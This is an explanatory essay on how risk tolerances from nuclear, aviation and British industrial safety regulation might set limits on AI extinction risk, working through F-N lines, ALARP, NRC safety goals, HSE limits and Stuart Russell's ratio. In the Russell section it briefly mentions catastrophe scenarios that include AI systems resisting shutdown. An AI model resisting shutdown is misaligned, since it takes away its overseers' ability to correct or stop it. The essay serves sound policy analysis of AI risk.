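# Consistency with other safety regulation as an argument about how much AI risk to tolerate

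## Acceptable risk and three arguments from consistency

Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemicals, medicines and cars can all kill people, so their regulators have had to decide how much risk of death to allow. Some regulators wrote a number into a rule, while the limits that others apply can only be inferred from what they approve and refuse. The highest level of risk that a regulator, company or society will accept from an activity is its risk tolerance. Governments have not agreed on a risk tolerance for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who debate what it should be often cite a precedent, which is a tolerance set for another hazard that they propose as a model for AI. They appeal to consistency, arguing that if a society should treat like risks alike, its limits on reactors and airliners should bear on its limits for AI. Some people conclude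 from this that AI needs very strict limits, others that it needs lenient ones, and others that existing regulation offers no guidance.

The comparison between AI and other safety-regulated technologies reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios also cited older estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from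 a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe.

The comparison has a weakness, because an airliner's accident rate comes from counting flights and crashes, and there is nothing to count for extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support the 10% figure and that it lends authority to a wild claim. Hinton concedes much of this. He told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess", a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But the objection concerns how large the risk is, not how large a risk society should tolerate. A limit on risk can be right even when the risk can't be measured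 reliably.

### The basic measures

In ordinary speech "risk" can mean the chance of a bad event or how bad it would be, and safety regulators need to consider both. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), strictly defined a risk as the probability that a named bad event will happen, either within a stated period or as the result of stated circumstances. HSE also distinguished "acceptable" from "tolerable", which most people use interchangeably. Accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it is, while tolerating it means living with it to gain some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible.

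A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that will be tolerated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts it with a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which serve as a stand-in for risk thresholds because abilities are easier to test than risks.

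A hypothetical industrial plant will illustrate the remaining terms. It has 1,000 neighbours, and once every 100,000 years, on average, it has an accident that kills all of them.

**Individual risk** is the yearly probability that the hazard kills one particular person. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* calculates it by multiplying the probability of an accident by the probability that the person dies if the accident happens. For a neighbour of the plant, that is 1/100,000 × 1, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If the accident killed only one neighbour in ten, each neighbour's risk would be 1 in a million a year. A limit on individual risk promotes fairness by stopping a society from imposing a disproportionate danger on a few people. In the strongest version, which HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* describes as an equity-based criterion, nobody may face a risk above the limit,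 whatever the benefits to everyone else.

**Expected deaths** are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The plant's expected deaths are 1/100,000 × 1,000, or 0.01 a year. That averages one death a century, although an accident would kill 1,000 people at once.

**Societal risk** is the yearly probability of a single event that kills many people. Regulators want a separate measure for it because individual risk and expected deaths don't distinguish one death every century from the loss of a whole village. If the plant never exploded but instead killed one neighbour every century, each neighbour would still run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and expected deaths would still be 0.01 a year.

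An **F-N criterion** picks up that difference. It limits the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people, and its usual form is

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where C is the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death and α sets how fast the limit tightens as N grows. At α = 1 the line is risk neutral: ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. At α = 2 it is risk averse, and ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Take C to be 1 in 100. The version of the plant that kills one neighbour a century just meets the limit under either slope. The exploding version just meets the neutral line, which allows 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years, but the averse line allows them only once in 100 million years, and the plant breaks it by a factor of 1,000.

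Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate a proof from 1997 that F-N lines can give inconsistent verdicts. If the two versions of the plant are each exactly at the neutral limit, the pair should be exactly at a limit twice as high. Instead, the pair comes out at about half that limit, because the test uses only the worst point of the combined curve and the two plants have their worst points at different values of N. Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise the average harm from accidents, for which expected deaths are the simplest measure.

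Some researchers also question expected deaths as a measure of risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent argued that losing N people is at least N times as bad for society as losing one. If so, expected deaths give a catastrophic risk the minimum weight it could deserve, and the proper weight depends on how averse to catastrophe one is. The mathematician Olle Häggström worries that expected deaths may instead give such risks too much weight. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure very seriously but does not think it settles the matter alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

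**ALARP**, or "as low as reasonably practicable", applies to risks that are neither intolerable nor trivial. The operator must keep reducing such a risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, and it deliberately favours safety. Suppose a stronger containment wall would halve the chance of the accident at the invented plant, averting 0.005 expected deaths a year, or 0.2 over forty years. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the wall is worth roughly £200,000, ignoring any discount for deaths far in the future. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner should build at any price below that. Under ALARP, the owner might well have to build at £300,000 and could surely refuse at £50 million. Between those prices somebody has to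 use judgement, because HSE has no formula, though it expects owners to accept a greater disproportion between cost and benefit when the risk is larger.

Finally, a regulator can look at total risk or at **marginal risk**, which is the risk a new system adds to a chosen baseline. If a second plant with the same explosion risk opens beside the first, it adds a marginal risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for each neighbour and brings the total to 2 in 100,000. A regulator who looks only at marginal risk could approve fifty such plants one after another. AI companies often consider marginal risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that they choose different baselines, including a company's own previous model and its competitors' models. If each new model is compared only with existing ones, total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

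### Units and subjects

To interpret a probability of death, we need to know what unit of exposure it covers and whom it applies to. For example, HSE's tables put the risk of death from a surgical anaesthetic at 1 in 25,000 per operation and the risk from rock climbing, based on figures from 1961, at 1 in 25,000 per hour. Someone who climbs for five hours every weekend climbs for 260 hours a year, so their yearly risk is about 1 in 100.

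The invented plant can look safe or alarming in the same way, without anyone altering a bolt:

| What the figure describes | Probability of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| One plant, per hour | about 1 in 880 million |
| One plant, per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| One plant, per 80-year lifetime | about 1 in 1,250 |
| 100 such plants, per year | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 such plants, per century | about 1 in 10 |

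The last row has the same probability as the headline figure for AI, but an accident in that row kills 1,000 people rather than everyone. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's individual risk is also about 1% a year, which is close to the weekend climber's.

Regulators in different industries measure risk in different units, each suited to its industry. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation authorities measure it per flight hour and nuclear authorities per reactor-year. Limits for rockets apply per launch, and those for cancer-causing chemicals often apply per lifetime. Comparing these numbers with a forecast for AI requires converting them first, and the choice of conversion can greatly change the result. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that 94% of 933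 Australians surveyed expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The article compares a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives a 600,000-fold gap. The 4,000 in the title seems to be based on yearly deaths instead, since 4,000 times aviation's 150 deaths a year is 600,000 deaths, or about five full Dreamliners a day. Both ratios support Noetel's conclusion, but they differ by a factor of 150, and neither compares a flight with anything an AI user does.

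Who or what a risk limit covers matters as much as the unit. TU Delft's example is a car with a technical fault that kills with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. If 1,000 people buy the car, the fault kills 0.01 people a year. If 10 million buy it, the fault kills 100 a year, and there may well be an outcry, although no single driver is in more danger than before. For AI, the mistake to avoid is treating a limit on the whole enterprise as a limit on each model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and gave 2% as his own. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the 35th.

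### Three arguments

The argument for strictness is the one implicit in the Boeing comparison. A post on the forum LessWrong, *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, makes it explicitly, with a long list of limits for buildings, bridges, dams, aircraft, rockets, reactors and carcinogens. One entry is the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose 1-in-16 yearly chance of collapse was unacceptable to the people who learned of it. The post's author concludes that tolerance for a gamble with everyone's lives should be considerably lower than tolerance for a collapsing skyscraper. The limits come in mixed units, so the list cannot be read straight down, but the reasoning does not need exact figures:

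1. Regulators hold hazards that could kill one person, or some hundreds, to very small probabilities.
2. Human extinction is a far worse harm than any of these.
3. The worse a harm is, the smaller the probability of it that a consistent society will tolerate, whatever activity it comes from.
4. Therefore society must hold extinction from AI to a smaller probability than it allows for those lesser harms.

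Few people would dispute the first two premises. The argument depends on premise 3, which makes severity decisive, so that no benefit or cost of control, however large, can raise the tolerance again.

Advocates of leniency start from what society puts up with. When HSE revised its document in 1992, traffic was killing more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, and HSE remarked that learning this does not stop anyone from using the roads. Their argument runs:

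1. Society lives with large and well-known tolls of death.
2. A toll that society lives with shows how much risk it finds acceptable, and so sets the standard for new activities.
3. Strict limits on AI would forbid risks whose expected deaths are no greater than those tolls.
4. Therefore strict limits on AI are a double standard.

This argument depends mainly on premise 2, which engineers know as the method of revealed preference. According to TU Delft, a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences used this method, assuming that accident statistics result from a process of optimisation by society and so reflect what society accepts. If we keep HSE's distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it, we should ask which of the two the road deaths reveal.

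The no-standard argument is sceptical of both. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged, across industries and countries, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The invented plant would exceed every one of those limits, by a factor of ten at one end and a million at the other. From disagreement on that scale the sceptic argues:

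1. Existing tolerances for similar harms conflict.
2. No good reason explains the conflict.
3. Limits that conflict for no good reason cannot justify a further limit.
4. Therefore existing tolerances cannot justify any limit for AI.

This argument depends on premise 2, and there is evidence on both sides. HSE said that it does not apply precisely the same limits to every industry because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others, which is at least a rough reason for the differences. But Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have taken their thresholds from other industries or jurisdictions, and the original reasons for a threshold may not apply where it was copied.

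## Nuclear power: safety goals and their use as a model for AI

Nuclear regulators once had to decide how much risk of disaster to allow when there were hardly any disasters to count, and AI now poses the same difficulty. Until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating the risk from an American power reactor. The regulator judged whether a plant posed an "undue risk" and put no number on the risk it was accepting. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, two official inquiries told the NRC to spell out its approach to reactor safety. The NRC held workshops with industry and public-interest groups, published a draft for comment and ran a two-year trial. In August 1986 it adopted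 safety goals, which were still unchanged in 2025.

### From 0.1% to a working target

The NRC began with two goals in words. Nobody should bear a significant additional risk to life and health because of a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing means. It then chose 0.1% as its measure of an insignificant addition, and the numbers follow in three steps:

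1. An average American's yearly risk of dying in some other kind of accident was about 5 in 10,000.
2. One-thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million. Reactor accidents may add no more than this to the yearly risk of prompt death for an average person living within a mile of the plant.
3. The yearly risk of dying from cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the plant may add no more than 2 in a million for people living within ten miles.

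Both objectives limit individual risk. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pointed out in 1985 that even the cancer objective, which the NRC had worded as protection for a population, does not depend on how many people are exposed. In 1980 the committee had proposed also limiting societal risk, with slightly more weight on accidents that kill many people at once. The NRC did not adopt a numerical limit of this kind. A plant beside a city and a plant beside a village can therefore meet the objectives equally well, although other NRC rules favour remote sites.

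Engineers can't easily check a 5-in-10-million risk of death, because they would have to estimate how often the core overheats, whether the containment building holds, where the wind blows and how quickly people nearby leave. So the NRC uses two stand-ins, much as AI companies test capabilities instead of risks. One is core damage, for which its benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The other is a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. NRC staff used existing risk studies to work out what frequency of large early releases would satisfy the objective for prompt deaths, and arrived at 1 in 100,000 a year. In round numbers, that frequency meets the objective if a release gives an average neighbour no more than a 1-in-20 chance of dying, since 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 5 in 10 million.

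An earlier stand-in for the health objectives was a guideline the NRC also proposed in 1986, that any "large release", early or not, should be rarer than 1 in a million a year. The NRC left its staff to define "large release". By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Using it would have lowered the tolerated risk without a decision to do so, and the NRC dropped the effort.

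For new designs, the American nuclear industry set itself a stricter core damage goal of 1 in 100,000 a year. The NRC praised the goal but declined to make it a requirement. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers recommend the same figure for new plants. Canada, Finland and Sweden set goals for large radioactive releases instead of deaths, at about 1 in a million a year in Canada, 1 in 2 million in Finland and 1 in 10 million in Sweden.

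A nuclear plant does not have to meet any of the American numerical goals to get a licence. The NRC wrote that its goals do not replace its regulations and cannot be the sole basis for a licensing decision. The 1983 version also excluded sabotage. The NRC said there was no basis for measuring that risk, and promised to do everything necessary to keep it very low.

### Russell's ratio

In a late-2025 interview with Damian Whitworth (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, used nuclear safety to estimate how far AI exceeds an acceptable level of risk. He argued that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a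 million times too dangerous to allow".

Official targets for meltdowns are much looser than that:

| Event | Highest yearly probability | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 | NRC benchmark |
| Core damage, new designs | 1 in 100,000 | US industry goal |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | NRC guideline |
| Large release | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | Canada, Finland, Sweden |
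| Prompt death of an average near neighbour | 1 in 2 million | NRC objective |
| Meltdown | 1 in 10 million | Russell |

Russell's figure is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. It matches Sweden's goal for large releases, which are much rarer than meltdowns because containment buildings usually hold. Russell may not be committed to that figure. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell has also put the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million a year, while keeping 1 in 100 million for extinction.

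The ratio also implies an estimate of how dangerous AI is today. Exceeding a limit of 1 in 100 million by a factor of 100,000 means a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, as does exceeding a limit of 1 in a billion by a factor of a million. Whitworth printed the remark beside estimates of catastrophe from Sundar Pichai (10%), Elon Musk (20%) and Dario Amodei (25%), none of which has a date attached. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the cumulative risk would take about 105 years to reach 10% and nearly 290 to reach 25%. People who offer such estimates seldom seem to have such long periods in mind. If the 10% applies to the next ten years, the yearly risk is about 1%, and AI exceeds Russell's limits by a factor of 1 million to 10 million. Given these premises, the original ratio is, if anything, too low.

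Russell sets the tolerable risk of extinction 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown. If we correct only the meltdown figure, to the NRC's 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit on extinction becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year, and an AI risk of 1 in 1,000 is still 100 to 1,000 times too high. But the NRC's benchmark is for one reactor, and a limit on extinction has to cover every AI developer together. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met the benchmark would suffer core damage about once a century. Setting the limit on extinction 10 to 100 times lower than that gives 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, and an AI risk of 1 in 1,000 would just meet the looser end of that range.

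Hardly anyone would accept that result, because the step is far too small. Most meltdowns would kill nobody straight away. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson 1982), a RAND Corporation study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cites a rough assumption from the 1970s that 2% of core melts would cause an early death. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. Even a risk-neutral limit, which tightens only in proportion to the number of deaths, would require a step far greater than 100. Russell's conclusion therefore depends much less on nuclear practice than on how steeply a limit should tighten as deaths increase, which the NRC's goals do not specify.

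The safety goals also don't cover much of what Russell fears. The scenarios in the interview include an engineered pandemic and attacks on financial markets and communications, started by people using AI or by AI systems resisting a shutdown. These look more like sabotage than equipment failure, and the NRC thought it had no basis for putting a number on the risk of sabotage.

Russell also has an objection that doesn't depend on a ratio. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he considers it a dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies gamble with everybody's life. Someone could agree with this objection and still reject every figure in the table.

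### Were the thresholds ever settled?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute also want AI held to standards from the nuclear age. They write about AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, and treat existential risk as speculative. In their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts in the United States deliberated and decided how much nuclear risk to accept, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Engineers have judged defence and safety-critical systems against thresholds of that kind ever since. No public body has done the same for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have set their own tolerances, and use a supposed race with China to excuse lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that AI models in defence and safety-critical systems should meet the thresholds already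 established. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

The consistency argument is most persuasive where AI becomes a component of something already regulated. If a language model ran a reactor's cooling pumps, the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 would still apply to the reactor, and no analogy between AI and nuclear power would be needed. A general-purpose model used by a billion people is not a component of any particular regulated system, so the argument there depends on whether nuclear thresholds really were a settled view of acceptable risk.

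Khlaaf and Myers West trace the safety goals to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis. As an example, they cite a proposal by Starr to limit any one person's risk from nuclear power to 1 in 10,000 a year, about the risk of routine living, with a lower design target of "10<sup>-8</sup> (0.1 deaths/yr/million)". The two figures for the target don't match, because 10<sup>-8</sup> is 1 in 100 million and 0.1 deaths per million people is 1 in 10 million. The mismatch was already in the abstract of Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, and the NRC history repeats it. Starr described the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which fits 10<sup>-8</sup> if that risk is 1 in a million a year and 10<sup>-7</sup> if it is 1 in 100,000. Solomon and Nelson, reviewing the proposal a year later, recorded the target as 10<sup>-8</sup>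 and remarked that Starr's goal and limit were a factor of 10,000 apart. So Starr probably meant 1 in 100 million, and the 0.1 should have been 0.01.

Either way, the NRC did not adopt Starr's proposal. Its objective for prompt deaths is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper limit and, on the more likely reading, 50 times looser than the design target. There was also little consensus for Starr to represent, according to Solomon and Nelson, who assessed about 90 proposed criteria. The suggested limits on core melts ranged from about 1 in 2 million a year to about 1 in 200 a year, and proposals orders of magnitude apart could have equally plausible justifications.

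Starr is also an awkward ally because his proposal closely resembles the arrangement Khlaaf and Myers West deplore in AI. He worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and wanted safety goals to rely heavily on the owners' financial interest in not wrecking their plants, with the NRC checking that they acted on it.

The history after 1982 supports their argument better. A public regulator heard from the industry and its critics, published drafts, tested the goals and then chose the numbers itself. That process is a good model for setting a tolerance for AI risk, but it doesn't show that 0.1% is the right number for AI.

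### Did strict nuclear rules favour coal?

Advocates of leniency draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history. They argue that strict safety rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and that the coal killed more people than the reactors would have.

The NRC's advisers supplied some of the best evidence for this. In 1980 its advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant causes 10 to 200 deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more electricity than a large reactor can generate in a year. For the same electricity from nuclear power, the committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2. A reactor expected to cause 11 such deaths would have failed, even if the coal plant built in its place caused 200. Over forty years, choosing coal over a large reactor that met the goal would have caused very roughly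 300 to 7,000 more deaths. In a letter published by the NRC (1980), the committee also observed that there were essentially no risk estimates for large accidents at hydroelectric dams, another alternative to nuclear power, though it thought the expected deaths "should not be insignificant". The NRC said in 1990 that a sample of plants did better than its health objectives, and that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations".

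These figures show that coal was deadlier, but not that safety rules stopped the reactors, since high interest rates, weak demand and botched construction also ended projects. The 1986 goals can't be to blame, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors years earlier. According to a LessWrong *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear regulation, regulators and industry both misunderstood the technology, their mistakes increased public mistrust, and "excessive and chaotic regulation" followed. Better estimates of risk then gradually made plants both safer and more efficient, though the reviewer isn't sure how much of this to believe. If Wellock is right, badly targeted rules did more damage than a low tolerance for risk. Governments could also have removed the double standard by cleaning up coal.

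The lesson carries over to AI only if restricting AI leaves people with something deadlier, as restricting nuclear power left them with coal. Diseases that AI might help to cure are a fair candidate, and a strict limit on AI could well lead to deaths from them. But the death tolls from coal and nuclear power were broadly similar in size, and it is hard to name a harm from delaying AI that is comparable in the same way to extinction.

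### A precedent under revision

The United States is rewriting parts of its nuclear rules, partly because of AI's demand for electricity. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes a series of executive orders from President Trump. One, from May 2025, gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, whether or not the design had a safety record. Another cited a global race to dominate AI and called for ten large new reactors to be under construction by 2030.

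The May order also criticized two foundations of radiation protection, the linear no-threshold model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The model holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no dose entirely safe. ALARA builds on the model and closely resembles ALARP. It requires operators to stay under the legal dose limits and then reduce doses further, as far as is reasonable. A worker at half the limit still benefits from a further cut if every dose carries some risk, but the money spent on that cut is wasted if low doses are harmless.

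The science is open to argument because researchers find it much harder at low doses to tell cancers caused by radiation from cancers with other causes (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Critics of the linear model add that cells repair some of the damage. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have considered these objections and kept the model because the alternatives lack robust data on people exposed to low doses.

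In 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. In July, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the dose limits would stay and that a "graded approach" would require more protection as workers' doses neared them. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and not lowering its standards. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA, and the NRC expected to finish its own rule within months. In late August, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the commission was still preparing the change.

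The proposal concerns radiation doses and does not change the core damage benchmark, so it hardly affects Russell's comparison. It matters more to people who admire nuclear regulation for requiring further improvement even after a limit is met. The NRC wants to remove that requirement, and it had already cut the same wording from its draft accident goals in 1983.

How far AI policy should follow the change depends on the reason for it. If the NRC had learned that low doses are harmless, the case for ALARA would have weakened, and people who apply the principle to AI should take that into account. If it is loosening the rule because data centres need power, an AI company that cited the looser rule as a precedent would be citing a concession made partly for its own benefit. Guerra and Khlaaf believe the second explanation. The administration says it wants "science-based" limits, but it asked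 for them in the same month it set its targets for new reactors, so its motives are hard to separate. Until they are clearer, the older standard is better evidence of what Americans will accept, because the NRC did not write it with AI in mind. Regulators around the world have also adopted ALARA, and a US repeal would not bind them.

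## The British tolerability limits and the claim that regulators agree

Britain's limits on risk also began with nuclear power, but they now cover industry in general. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk workers and the public should tolerate. HSE did so in 1988, invited comments, and revised the guidelines in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. In 2001 it restated the framework for all the hazards it regulates. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over HSE's nuclear work, still treats tolerability as central to its decisions.

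The limits apply to one person's yearly risk of death:

| | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

An operator whose risk is unacceptable must reduce it or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to carry on. If the risk is below 1 in a million, HSE does not usually ask the operator to reduce it further, although the law still requires any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

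### Where the figures came from

HSE set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year because that was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. Over a forty-year career, the limit adds up to a risk of about 1 in 25.

HSE set the limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers. It thought the public's limit should clearly be at least that much lower, and noted that the result happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It set the lower boundary at one in a million a year, which is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, a risk that people don't change their lives to avoid. In 2001 HSE also compared this boundary with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a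 lifetime, or 10,000 times more.

Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted the public limit to be 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for large plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could broadly achieve it. So the British figures depend on what engineers can achieve as well as on what people will tolerate. Barnes and HSE also differed by a factor of ten over the same hazard in the same country.

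HSE said in 2001 that the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice, because it had derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year. Public concern also tends to force action long before a risk reaches the limit. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government brought in licences for adventure centres, even though the historic risk of death was low.

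Anyone who cites 1 in 10,000 as the risk that the British public accepts from industry is therefore citing an upper limit. Most of the actual risks are much smaller, and the ALARP requirement is meant to keep them that way.

### The fifty-death limit

HSE's limit on societal risk comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations beside the Thames. HSE surveyed the site and recommended improvements, which it calculated reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 2001 HSE generalized from this case that the risk from a single major industrial activity is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year.

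The frequency is the same as at Canvey, but the harm is different. "Casualties" can include the injured, so converting 1,500 casualties into 50 deaths takes judgement. HSE also warned that the rule applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Applying it to AI is even harder to justify.

The rule also fixes only one point on an F-N line, which shows how often accidents of each size may happen. If the line is risk neutral, meaning that permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, accidents with 1,000 deaths may happen once in 100,000 years. The limit drops to once in 2 million years if permitted frequency falls with the square of the deaths.

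In its 1988 guidelines, HSE tried to limit the risk from a whole programme of reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. It dropped this limit in 1992 because nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and competing utilities would propose new stations one at a time. HSE conceded that there must be some maximum number of reactors that Britain could tolerate, but it limited the risk from each plant instead. A regulator of AI would have much the same problem, since competing companies release models one at a time, and limiting the risk from each model would leave the total risk without a numerical limit.

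### The case for convergence

The best evidence that regulators agree comes from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey of limits from around the world by Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. The London Underground uses Britain's pair of figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, for its passengers. The International Maritime Organization suggests the same pair for ships' passengers and people ashore. Hong Kong limits the risk from a hazardous installation to 1 in 100,000. The Netherlands sets its limit at 1 in a million, as do Western Australia for new installations and Malaysia for residential areas.

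These authorities regulate different hazards under different legal systems, and they answer to different publics. They could have chosen from a wide range, since HSE's examples of yearly risk run from 1 in 100 for a keen rock climber to 1 in 10 million for lightning. Yet most of them settled between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If they reached those figures separately, a better explanation than coincidence is that they all found roughly how much danger people will let others impose on them. AI developers also impose danger on others, so a government could adopt the same range for AI instead of working out an acceptable risk from scratch.

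But the limits in this range serve different purposes. In the Netherlands, a risk of 1 in a million a year is the most that a hazardous plant may impose on a neighbour, whereas in Britain it is the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements. A plant that exposed its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would exceed the Dutch limit tenfold, but HSE could allow it if the operator had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Actual risks in the two countries may well differ less than the rules do, because ALARP should push most British risks towards the bottom of the range.

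The limits also differ in legal force. Berg (2008), in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making*, reports that most countries treat such figures as targets, and that Britain and the Netherlands are unusual in requiring operators to demonstrate compliance, though HSE itself calls its criteria guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

Some of the agreement disappears once the limits are in the same units. The US Environmental Protection Agency's limits on cancer risk from air pollution, as the National Academies describe them, are also 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but per lifetime rather than per year. Spread over seventy years, they become about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 70 million a year, so the looser American limit is close to the strictest British one.

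Koessler and colleagues give the British public limits for the nuclear industry as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year". HSE, which was the nuclear regulator when it set them, defined the upper limit as the yearly risk to any individual member of the public from any single large plant. The phrase "per plant-year" leaves out the individual. If 1,000 people live beside a plant and each runs a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant just meets HSE's limit, although it kills one of them every ten years on average. A reader who took "per plant-year" to mean that the plant may kill somebody only once in 10,000 years would think the limit 1,000 times stricter than it is in this case.

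### Copying

Agreement among regulators is good evidence only if they decided independently. Koessler and colleagues looked at thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and found that most regulators appear to have copied their thresholds, which may explain why so many use 1 in a million a year. Their review was not systematic, and "appear" is their word. But copying is easy to find. *Risk criteria*, by the risk consultancy DNV, suggests that an organisation in need of criteria could simply choose from those that others use.

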